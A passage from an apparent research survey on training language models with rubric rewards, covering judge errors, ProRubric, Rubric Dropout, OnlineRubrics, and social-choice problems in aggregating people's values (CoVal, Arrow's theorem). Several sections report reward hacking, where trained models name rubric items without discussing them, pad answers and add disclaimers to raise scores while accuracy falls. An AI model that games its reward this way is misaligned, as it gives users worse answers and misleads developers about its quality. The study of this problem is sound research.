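On short programming problems with three tests each, a small model trained with POLPO passed all the tests 44.7 percent of the time. The figure was 42.5 percent when the model was trained with GRPO on the share of tests passed, and 42.0 percent with a version of POLPO that ranked answers by that share. For a larger model, the three figures were 67.9, 66.6 and 67.4 percent. POLPO's lead over the version that ranked by share is small compared with the variation between training runs, but its lead over GRPO is not. On prompts with one to five checkable instructions, POLPO scored 61.3 percent and GRPO 57.1 percent. Leaving conflicts unranked evidently doesn't prevent a model from learning, at least when a single answer can pass every check.

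Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge that a group teaches the model nothing if no answer in it dominates another. Long rubrics make this more likely. Suppose each answer has an even chance of meeting each of $K$ criteria, independently of the others. The chance that one of two answers dominates is then

$$2\left[\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^K - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^K\right]$$

The chance that one answer in a pair dominates the other is 59 percent for 3 criteria, 8 percent for 11 (the median in HealthBench) and about 1 in 2,800 for 30 (roughly the average in RubricHub). The last figure is too low, because all the answers in a group often meet or fail the same criteria. If only 15 of the 30 vary, the chance is 2.7 percent, or about 3 of the 120 pairs in a group of 16. Good answers also tend to meet many criteria at once, which makes dominance more common than calculated here.

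Some training methods also lose information by dropping any answer that is above the group's average on one reward and below it on another. In *GPDPO*, a preprint on training models to use software tools, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that 87 to 88 percent of the dropped answers either dominated or were dominated by at least one other answer in the group, and that 23 to 27 percent matched the correct tool calls exactly. They put the comparisons where one answer dominated another back into training and report better results than with dropping alone. But their experiments used only two or three rewards, so dominance was much easier to find than it would be with a typical medical rubric.

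In many conflicts between answers, the values themselves are compatible. An answer to the parent could name the urgent signs, give the dose and stay brief and calm. If the model happens to write such an answer, that answer dominates both A and B, and training can favor it without weighing the criteria against each other. When the criteria exclude each other, as with "mentions every possible cause" and "uses fewer than 50 words", no such answer exists. Training that abstains then doesn't push the model toward either criterion, so the model largely keeps whatever undocumented balance its earlier training produced.

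A declared partial trade-off could help here too. POLPO accepts any set of comparisons in which A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. Comparisons on which every allowed weighting agrees always meet this condition. A developer could therefore publish limits on the weighting, such as 0.2 and 0.4, train only on the comparisons those limits settle, and narrow them if too few comparisons remain. This approach still needs to be tested against ordinary weights on long rubrics.

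## What training on a rubric rewards and what it neglects

Weights, limits and rankings apply only to criteria that somebody has written down. Suppose the fever rubric listed just the urgent signs and the dose. Answer A would get full marks, and making answers longer or more frightening would not lower the model's score. If longer answers also included the dose more often, training would make the model's answers longer.

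*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* puts a limit on how far this can mislead training. It assumes that an answer's true value is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, some of which are missing from the rubric. If $g$ is the average direction in which training moves the model's parameters, then

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \rVert \le S \times (\text{total weight of the missing criteria})$$

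where $S$ measures how strongly the probabilities of the model's answers depend on its parameters. With nothing missing, the two directions are the same. The formula gives only an upper limit, so it takes experiments to find out how much quality training really trades away.

### Errors by the judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a May 2026 Scale AI preprint by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, separates two causes of reward hacking. Either the judge wrongly marks a criterion as met, or it applies the rubric correctly but the rubric omits something important.

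Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts with rubrics from RubricHub. In each field, they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the judges' verdicts but had no part in the training. Before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92 percent of criteria, and the weak judge agreed on 83 percent in medicine and 76 percent in science.

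Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what share of the weight of the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit was rejected by the whole panel. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise of about 25 points when trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge.

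The weak and strong judges made similar kinds of mistakes. According to a model that classified 53,447 of them, 36 percent were cases where the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. For example, if a criterion about fever asked how much medicine to give and how often, a judge might accept the amount alone. In another 35 percent, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the precise claim.

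HealthBench scores show the cost of a weak judge. With the strong judge, the medical model's score rose from 21.4 to 31.6 percent. With the weak judge, it peaked at 29.3 and then fell to 27.7, losing about a fifth of the gain. (The paper puts the loss at a quarter.)

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. As the model learns to do unprompted what the rubric asks, the two likelihoods move closer together. This measure had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores. But it only tracks progress toward the rubric, so developers can't use it to detect problems with a quality that the rubric leaves out.

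### The same judges without the rubric

To look for such gaps, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original model's answers on 500 prompts. A panel of three models judged each pair once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent without it. Leaving out ties, it switched from the trained model to the original when the rubric was removed on 304 of 432 prompts.

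Without the rubric, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. Conciseness fell most, and the answers nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

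The content of the rubrics suggests why. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model sort 12,956 criteria by what the judge must check. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2 percent of the weight. Criteria that require correctness or the absence of a fault carried 8.6 percent. During training, the share of the first kind that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The share met rose most for disclaimer criteria, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent.

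This imbalance comes partly from how developers build rubrics. RubricHub's rubrics, for example, have no penalties, so little stops a model from adding more material. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is also easier than listing all the ways it could be misleading or bloated. Still, the evidence for this explanation is correlational. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the "present" criteria tended to be longer and to contain more false claims, though the proportion of claims that were false was no higher.

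#### Which panel is right

The split alone doesn't show that the trained model got worse, because the judges without the rubric are also models with instructions of their own. Those instructions were to score the five qualities in the table, pay special attention to factual correctness, and rate a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors. This is close to a general rubric with implicit aggregation. The experiment therefore compares instructions that mostly reward coverage with instructions that favor accuracy and brevity. A patient who wants every possibility explained might prefer the answers that the first instructions reward.

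The human evidence in the paper covers only single criteria, not which of the two models gave better answers overall. Experts marked whether answers to 100 medical and 100 science prompts met each criterion, giving about 3,200 verdicts per field. The panel's members matched these verdicts with a macro-F1 of 0.79 to 0.81. This agreement supports the findings on judge error, although the answers came from older GPT-4 models and the rubrics weren't RubricHub's.

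The effect was smaller on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics and 22.5 percent of the weight is on correctness or the absence of faults. Leaving out ties, the panel preferred the trained model on 68 percent of prompts when it used the rubric and the original model on 57 percent when it didn't. The overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each model only once per setting, so they can't say how much the results vary between runs.

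### How easy criteria make up for a critical one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a September 2026 preprint, accepts that trained models get worse in this way but attributes the decline more to the weighted sum than to the missing criteria.

In the fever case, suppose answer D calmly gives the right dose in one line but doesn't mention the signs that need urgent care. It earns 3 points for the dose and 2 for brevity, so it scores 0.5, the same as answer A, which names the signs. Now suppose the rubric gains three easy criteria worth 2 points each, for advice on fluids, rest and light clothing. If D meets all three and B meets none, D scores 11/16, or 0.69, and B scores 7/16, or 0.44. A parent would probably still choose B, because advice about clothing doesn't make up for missing an emergency. But each criterion is worth a fixed number of points however hard it is to meet, so the model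 can raise its reward fastest by learning the easy ones.

Before any training, the researchers checked this incentive by editing the original model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the answer's most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from a harmless paraphrase. Adding a needless, risky test made almost no difference to the reward.

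They then trained Qwen3-4B with a weighted sum. Training raised its "coverage", the score on HealthBench's criteria for individual cases, from 26.6 to 32.1. But it lowered "appropriateness", the score on the consensus criteria (such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly), from 54.1 to 26.0.

In one HealthBench conversation, the user writes only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria. One criterion is that a referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

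### Criteria that must hold together

The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In the fever rubric, one group might combine naming the urgent signs (5) with avoiding needless alarm (3), and another the dose (3) with brevity (2). Both columns of the table state the penalty as a merit, so the weights add up to 13.

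| Answer | Weighted sum | Grouped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: signs and dose, long and alarming | 0.62 | 0 |
| B: signs, brief and calm, no dose | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| D: dose, brief and calm, no signs | 0.62 | 0.38 |

D now scores well below B. But A scores zero because it has one fault in each group, even though it names the signs and gives the right dose. If the signs and the dose were in one group and calm and brevity in the other, A would score 0.62 and B 0.38. The grouping therefore matters as much as the weights, and a reader could reasonably object to the grouping used here.

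Grouping also changes what the model gains by improving on a single criterion. If the model meets each criterion independently of the others, then raising its chance of meeting criterion $i$ is worth

$$\frac{\text{weight of the group}}{\text{total weight}} \times \text{chance of meeting the rest of the group}$$

for each unit of probability. Under the weighted sum, the dose is always worth 3/13, or 0.23. In a group with brevity, it is worth only 0.04 to a model that is brief one time in ten, and 0.35 to one that is brief nine times in ten.

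In ProRubric, a model forms the groups before training and rewrites each as a paragraph that ends with a failure clause. The clause names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that rules out credit whatever else the answer contains. The judge then gives one verdict per group.

The researchers compared several rewards on the same medical prompts, training three models with each:

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
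| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, plus a criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Original criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall mark for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |

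ProRubric raised appropriateness by 10.8 points over the ordinary weighted sum without reducing coverage. The model trained with it answered the feverish baby's parent in 5,277 characters and met both criteria. With the larger Qwen3-8B, ProRubric scored 45.8 on appropriateness, compared with 29.5 for the weighted sum. ProRubric still fell far short of the original models, which scored 54.1 and 62.5. The researchers describe this as a trade-off, since the original 4B model's cautious answers score well on appropriateness but fail most of the criteria for individual cases.

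The third row gives reason to doubt that editing a rubric's weights will fix it. The researchers tripled the weight of every critical criterion and removed the weight from formatting and duplicates, but appropriateness didn't improve. Shorter answers barely helped. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model restored appropriateness, but only by preventing the model from learning much.

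The researchers conclude that the way a rubric combines its criteria largely causes the damage. Their own table also supports the explanation by Mahmoud and colleagues, however. Adding one criterion, which asks the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, recovered 8.2 points, nearly as much as the 8.9 from grouping alone. Using ProRubric with the added criterion brought appropriateness to 43.1. Missing criteria and compensation both seem to matter. (The researchers leave this criterion out of ProRubric because it asks for nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria.)

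The last row favors holistic judgment. When the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark, the model did about as well as with ProRubric, though nobody could recompute that mark. ProRubric gives readers more information, but only if the developer publishes the grouped version, because the original rubric doesn't show which criteria cancel each other's credit. Scoring by group can still be harsh. In one example, about a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric condenses 32 criteria into four groups. One group carries 118 of the 233 points, and an answer loses all 118 if it doesn't explain how pain from one part of the body can be felt in another.

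Physicians wrote the criteria for appropriateness, so these results are more closely tied to human judgment than the split between Mahmoud and colleagues' panels is. But a model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied the criteria. It scored 0.62 for agreement with physicians' verdicts, compared with 0.65 for the average physician, and did worst on the criteria about complex responses.

### Dropping criteria at random

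*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), another preprint, keeps the criteria and their weights but ignores a random selection of the criteria at each training step. Within a step, all the answers to a prompt are graded on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. If a step leaves out only the penalty for needless alarm, A scores higher than B, but B scores higher when the penalty counts again. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a reward only some of the time, while an answer that is better on many criteria usually wins.

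The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers to prompts outside the training set. Without dropout, the 8B model's medical score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72 percent. In science, the score from Sonnet fell more than 21 points from its peak.

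The table gives the outside judge's average score between steps 400 and 600, with no dropout and with about 30 or 50 percent of the criteria left out.

| Model | Medicine: none | 30% | 50% | Science: none | 30% | 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

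Dropout mainly slows the decline. In most cases, the best scores during training were about the same with and without it, and for the 8B model in science, the peak without dropout, 67.5, was well above the later average with dropout. A developer who can have a stronger judge check the model occasionally could instead stop training at the peak, but this would protect only what the judge measures. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50, long before scores began to decline in Yang and colleagues' medical run.

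The smaller gains are also uncertain, because most settings had only one training run. Yang and colleagues ran the 4B medical model twice with 50 percent dropout. One run averaged 26.2, as in the table, and the other 23.1, which is no better than training without dropout. Their second method, Block Dropout, has the same problem. It leaves out similarly worded criteria together, so that the model can't keep earning reward for the same trick through a near-copy. They report a gain of 2.8 points over ordinary dropout for this model, based on the later run of each kind. In the earlier pair of runs, Block Dropout did 1.1 points worse. Its gains of 0.8 to 2.2 points in the other five comparisons come from single runs.

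POW3R, which shifts weight toward criteria on which the answers differ, did worse than ordinary training in this test, with a medical score of 27.0. However, Yang and colleagues used a simplified version of it.

Of the remedies discussed here, dropout keeps the rubric used in training closest to the published one. Each step uses only some of the criteria, but every criterion has roughly the same chance of being included, so the stated weights still describe the reward on average. An auditor could also reconstruct which criteria each step used, because the selection depends only on the prompt's identifier and the step number.

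### Adding criteria during training

OnlineRubrics, the method in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, is meant to fill gaps in the rubric as they appear. For each prompt, a model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the model in training and one from an earlier version of it. The comparing model writes new criteria for differences the rubric doesn't cover, gives them weights and removes duplicates. This adds about eight criteria to human-written rubrics, which average 10 criteria for general prompts and 18 for expert ones.

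In one example, the rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky in the presence of carbon dioxide. An answer gets all 9 even if it adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid, and a useful remark that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide earns nothing. Comparing answers can expose both problems. The method is also meant to catch unexpected tricks, such as answers that persuade the judge by praising their own relevance. Some of the new criteria penalize excessive lists and detail, the kind of padding Mahmoud and colleagues found.

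The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with OnlineRubrics and with the human rubrics alone. When the comparison answers came from the previous step, OnlineRubrics outscored the human rubrics by 63.2 to 61.0 on held-out general prompts and by 41.5 to 39.2 on expert prompts. It also raised the win rate on AlpacaEval from 46.4 to 55.0 percent. Adding a fixed set of general requirements to every rubric instead gave 44.4 percent, so the gain seems to depend on criteria that fit the prompt.

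Part of that gain may come from longer answers. When AlpacaEval corrects for length, the win rate rises only from 28.0 to 30.4 percent. By the corrected measure, training on the human rubrics alone brought no improvement over the original model's 28.2 percent. The experiments also don't track an independent measure of quality over a long training run, so they show better final scores but not that OnlineRubrics prevents a later decline.

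The remedy makes the training rubric much harder to inspect. A parent who read the original fever rubric wouldn't see the criteria a model had added or the weights it gave them. The developer would have to publish every version, and the criteria for a single prompt can change each time training returns to it. People could read the published versions, but they couldn't contest an added criterion until it had already affected the model.

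### Rubrics compared with preference reward models

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a more optimistic case for rubrics. It observes that a reward is especially unreliable among the highest-scoring answers, where it has to distinguish excellent answers from good ones. The researchers therefore write criteria by contrasting strong answers with each other, and they report that these rubrics reduce over-optimization, in which a model's reward keeps rising after its answers have stopped improving. If the developer publishes the final rubric, readers can inspect it, but they would also need the contrasted answers to see why it contains a given criterion.

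The later results suggest that this isn't enough on its own. RubricHub's final step also compares two strong answers and adds criteria that separate them, yet Mahmoud and colleagues, Yang and colleagues and the ProRubric researchers all found reward hacking when they trained on its rubrics. Separating good answers from excellent ones may not help much if the new criteria again ask mainly for more content. (RubricHub's method isn't identical to the one in *Chasing the Tail*, so this is not a direct test.)

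Yang and colleagues note that their curves resemble those in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, where Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that quality first rises and then falls as a model is optimized against a learned reward model. Rubric rewards appear to have the same problem. They could still be more resistant to it than preference reward models, but none of the three experiments with RubricHub tested this by training a preference reward model on the same prompts.

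Whether training on a rubric does harm also depends on the subject. The ProRubric researchers used four general criteria to compare models before and after training with a weighted sum. Scores for appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative and other writing. This may be partly because naming an item without discussing it earned a substantial reward in medicine and almost none in writing or science. But adding correct but unrequested material raised the reward in all four fields, so the researchers can't fully explain why writing improved.

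Their judges also disagreed about the science answers. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original model in only 1 percent of the science pairs it decided, while GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, preferred it in 90 percent. The trained model's answers were more complete, but only DeepSeek judged that this justified their length. In medicine, both judges preferred the original model, in 66 and 94 percent of the pairs they decided. In writing, both almost always preferred the trained one.

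## Whether one rubric can stand for many people

Even if the fever rubric left out nothing important and the judge applied it without error, it would still have a single set of weights, and the parents who use the chatbot don't all weigh its criteria the same way. A developer who publishes one rubric has chosen how to combine those parents' views, often without explaining the choice.

### Five parents and two answers

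Five parents compare answers A and B on three criteria: which is easier to act on, which has the better tone, and which covers more of what a parent needs. They agree that the criteria are equally important.

| Parent | Easier to act on | Better tone | Better coverage | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B | B | B |
| 2 | B | A | B | B |
| 3 | B | B | A | B |
| 4 | A | A | A | A |
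| 5 | A | A | A | A |
| Majority | A | A | A | B |

One developer takes the parents' majority view on each criterion and then applies the rubric, which gives A full marks and B none. Another developer lets each parent apply the rubric first and then counts the results, and B wins by 3 to 2. The developers used the same criteria, weights and parents, but did the two steps in a different order.

Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. *Voting paradoxes and referenda* presents an example by Hans Daudt and Douglas Rae with two parties and four groups of voters, three with 20 percent of the electorate each and one with 40 percent. The five parents divide in the same proportions. According to *Two aggregation paradoxes in social decision making* (2012), the result in such cases depends on the level at which the group combines its judgments.

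Changing the weights doesn't help as long as every criterion has less than half the total. The first three parents each favor B on two criteria, which together outweigh the third. If tone alone had more than half the weight, parent 2 would switch to A, and both developers would choose A.

There is a case for A, which wins nine of the 15 judgments in the table, and two of the parents find nothing better in B. But most of the parents would rather receive B, and someone who sees only the rubric and A's perfect score can't know that.

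### CoVal

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried to build rubrics from the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. They collected criteria from these people using synthetic prompts on which people's values differ. One prompt is about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, and another is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In a third, a manager who considers women too emotional for leadership asks how to legally avoid hiring them.

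Each participant saw up to 20 prompts and did the following for each one:

- They ranked four answers that a model had written to reflect different viewpoints.
- They rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10, with negative numbers for things an answer should avoid.
- If they wished, they wrote criteria of their own and rated those too. Other participants didn't see these.

Language models then removed criteria that were irrelevant, unclear or contradictory, such as "be neutral and take a position on one side". This left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, which CoVal-full contains along with their ratings. Each prompt has on average 15.4 criteria and 16.7 participants. If everyone who saw a prompt rated the same six ready-made criteria, about nine of the 15 criteria each come from a single person.

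The score for CoVal-full adds up the contributions of all the criteria an answer meets and divides the sum by the highest achievable score. Each criterion contributes

$$\text{mean rating} \times (\text{number of raters})^{1/4}$$

The second factor gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but it grows slowly. A criterion that 16 people rated at 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10 points, the same as a criterion that one participant wrote and rated at 10. If eight people rate a criterion at 8 and another eight rate it at −8, its mean is zero, so it has as little effect on the score as a criterion nobody cares about, and readers have to look at the published ratings to see the disagreement.

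#### From 15 criteria to four

CoVal-core is a shorter version. A procedure combining language models and human review rewrote all the criteria in positive form, merged those with the same meaning and adjusted their ratings. It then selected up to four highly rated criteria that were compatible with each other. The score is the share of these criteria that an answer meets, so the ratings help determine which criteria are kept but not how much each one counts.

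This selection settles disagreements. For the question about Senegal, participants favored a criterion that the answer should stick to the economic advantages and add no moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it. They also favored criteria on gender equality, patriarchal power and Islamic context. The core rubric requires the answer to mention gender equality but drops the criterion about sticking to the economic advantages. For the manager, the full version rewards both a clear moral objection and a neutral tone that doesn't scold, but the core version includes neither.

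Other researchers have also dealt with disagreement by dropping disputed material. RubricBench's reviewers kept only criteria that both annotators supported, and the community-written image rubrics omit a detail that participants disputed. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that CoVal-core often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among their participants. They also warn that the models' quirks can influence which criteria count as unclear, redundant or conflicting. They published the full version too, so critics can at least compare the two.

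#### How well the scores predict people's choices

In a second study, 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones ranked new sets of answers to 140 of the prompts. Each set contained the answer the crowd had previously ranked highest, a rewrite that incorporated up to three of the crowd's criteria, and a rewrite aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity. When two answers had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Results were similar for the new participants, who came from 31 countries.

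The scores predicted the crowd's average ranking better than they predicted individual participants' rankings, matching the order of 75 percent of the pairs with CoVal-full and 76 percent with CoVal-core. Some of that difference is probably noise, because averaging evens out careless choices. On the original four answers, the scores matched the crowd on only 61 percent of the pairs with CoVal-full and 58 percent with CoVal-core, even though participants had read those answers just before rating the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of answers are hard to compare.

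One of the core rubrics grades answers to a parent who asks for help talking to a child "about our beliefs on being gay". It requires a neutral tone without personal opinions, but also requires the answer to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A parent with traditional religious beliefs could reasonably object that the second requirement violates the first. GPT-5-Chat got credit for both, although its answer left a blank for the family to fill in with its own belief.

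Hitzig and colleagues suggest that anyone who objects to a criterion lower its weight or remove it, then check whether the models' ranking changes. The parent couldn't do this with only a record of which answer the crowd preferred.

### The survey on OpenAI's Model Spec

CoVal grew out of OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), an earlier study with the same participants. That study compared their rankings of the four answers with the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to its reading of the Model Spec, and the participants, who didn't read the document, agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time.

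Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure depends on how one model interpreted the document. OpenAI notes that this model had already trained on human preference data, which probably influenced its interpretation. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the model's training rather than from the text.

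Researchers and models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. They had some good reasons not to simply adopt the participants' judgments. For instance, a participant judging one answer about politics isn't considering whether the same permissive rule could enable mass manipulation. But the participants never saw the final proposals, so nobody checked whether the changes matched what they had meant.

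The survey also focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research. Outsiders can study those disagreements with CoVal because it includes the criteria and ratings. In both projects, however, OpenAI chose the prompts, and participants had to be able to read English. About a third of them lived in the United States.

### Agreement on weights isn't enough

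The disagreements described so far are mostly about what an answer should do. People who agree on that can still see the same answer differently. Pan and colleagues, who built TradeoffBench, measured this with a dataset called MultiPref. In it, four people compare each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and each person picks an overall winner.

For each rater, they applied TradeoffBench's dominance rule first to that rater's own marks and then to the average marks of the other three. They compared both results with the rater's overall choice.

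| Marks used | Comparisons | Contradicts the rater's overall choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rater's own | 2,707 | 16 (0.6%) |
| Average of the other three | 2,707 | 780 (28.8%) |

Contradictions were less frequent with the rater's own marks for 73 of the 80 raters, and equally frequent for the other seven. Averaging wasn't the cause, because disagreement rose by 29.4 percentage points when Pan and colleagues used the marks of just one other rater on the 2,175 comparisons usable for this check.

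Different weights can't explain the gap either, because an answer that does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one will score higher under any set of positive weights. Even if all the parents agreed on the fever rubric's weights, they could still disagree about which answer is better. Two parents may both want to take off 3 points for needless alarm, but one may find answer A's list of illnesses frightening while the other finds it thorough.

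The gap reflects more than differences in perception. As in HUMAINE, raters may have made their marks fit their overall choice, which would lower the first figure. Careless marks by the other raters would raise the second. To find out how much carelessness contributes, researchers could ask the raters to mark the same answers again after a few weeks.

When people differ in both their weights and their perceptions, combining their views can reverse a preference they all share. Suppose each of three parents gives a weight of 0.6 to a different criterion and 0.2 to each of the other two. Each thinks B is better on the criterion that matters most to them and A is better on the other two. All three then prefer B, by 0.6 to 0.4. But on every criterion, two of the three parents favor A. If a developer averages the weights and takes the majority view on each criterion, A gets full marks and B gets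 none.

### Arrow's theorem and when it applies

Social choice theory studies how groups can combine individual judgments into one decision. Its most famous result is a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, a preprint, apply it to benchmarks by treating each criterion as a voter that ranks the models. With at least two voters and three options, no method of combining the rankings can satisfy all of these conditions:

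- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a complete ranking without contradictions.
- If every voter ranks X above Y, the combined ranking does too.
- No single voter always determines the result.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the voters rank those two, not on where they rank other options.

Majority voting, for example, can produce a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues looked at HELM MMLU, which reports accuracy, speed and answer length for language models in 57 subjects. In formal logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and length. They searched sets of three accuracy and efficiency measures and found such cycles in 51 of the subjects.

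Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles but breaks the last condition. In high school world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until the researchers added Llama 2 to the comparison. GPT-3.5 then moved ahead, although neither model's results had changed. Similar reversals occurred in 44 subjects.

Most rubrics avoid this problem, because Arrow's theorem applies to criteria only if they supply nothing but rankings and any ranking is possible. A yes-or-no criterion can only sort answers into two groups, which rules out most rankings. If the weights are fixed, the total scores always give a consistent order, and adding a third answer doesn't change which of the first two is ahead. Criteria with graded scores also work if a point means the same thing on every criterion, but then somebody has to decide how many points of brevity are worth as much as the right dose.

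Combining several people's rankings can be difficult even when each person is consistent. Three parents can each use their own weighted checklist to rank answers A, B and D consistently, and majorities can still prefer A to B, B to D and D to A. No single rubric causes this cycle, which appears only when the developer combines the parents' rankings.

Gordienko and colleagues also describe patterns that rule out cycles. In one, the options can be lined up so that every voter has a favorite position and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. For instance, parents might disagree only about how long the answer should be, each preferring answers closer to their own ideal length. Majority voting then gives a consistent ranking. In the HELM MMLU data, the rankings from all 57 subjects fit this pattern for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures tested,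 or about 41 percent. A developer could check for such patterns before assuming that a fair ranking is impossible.

### Fairness conditions that a linear reward can fail

The rubric formula is a linear reward, meaning a weighted sum of an answer's features, with the verdicts as the features. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, preprint, October 2026) discusses two conditions that such a reward should meet when it combines many people's rankings. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward to rank every pair of answers as the majority does, as long as the majority preferences don't form a cycle.

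A rubric that adds up weighted scores can fail even when everyone agrees, because a weighted sum can't produce every ranking. Suppose three answers differ only in length, with 50, 150 and 250 words, and all the parents in a group prefer the middle one. A positive weight on length ranks the 250-word answer first, and a negative weight ranks the 50-word answer first. Only two of the six possible orders are available, and neither puts the middle answer first.

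Training can miss a suitable linear reward even when one exists. Nasipuri and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Ge and colleagues showing that the usual methods of fitting a linear reward to people's comparisons can violate both Pareto optimality and majority consistency. One such method is Bradley–Terry, which uses the same formula as comparative judgment. Because it fits all the comparisons together as closely as possible, it can get a unanimous one wrong. In 2026, Hollender and Kraiczy showed that somewhat more complex formulas can fail in the same way. They also found that an even spread of comparisons restores Pareto optimality but not majority consistency.

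Nasipuri and colleagues add a correction to each answer's reward, just large enough to meet the conditions. But these corrections exist only for answers people have already compared, so they don't help with new ones. The researchers therefore also propose choosing the weights by trading off the size of the corrections against the number of violations that remain without them. On a dataset of real preferences, this method produced about 16 percent fewer violations than the Bradley–Terry method.

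A simpler option is to add the missing feature to the rubric. A criterion such as "is between 100 and 200 words long" lets the middle answer score highest. But the rubric writer has to know that people want this, and can't learn it from the weights alone. These results concern weights that developers fit to many people's preferences. If experts choose the weights directly, as in HealthBench, the procedure doesn't ensure that the scores follow the preferences of a majority of patients, or even of a unanimous group.

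### Reporting more than one result

Developers can show disagreement by publishing several results. For the five parents, they could report that A wins each criterion by 3 to 2 and that B wins overall by 3 to 2. Hitzig and colleagues recommend reporting results for different weightings or for subgroups of participants when people are divided. This is similar to using admissible weightings when criteria conflict, except that here each weighting is one that actual people hold.

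The MultiPref results suggest that weightings alone wouldn't be enough. If parents disagree about whether answer A is alarming, the developer would also need to publish separate verdicts on that criterion, but a single AI judge gives only one.

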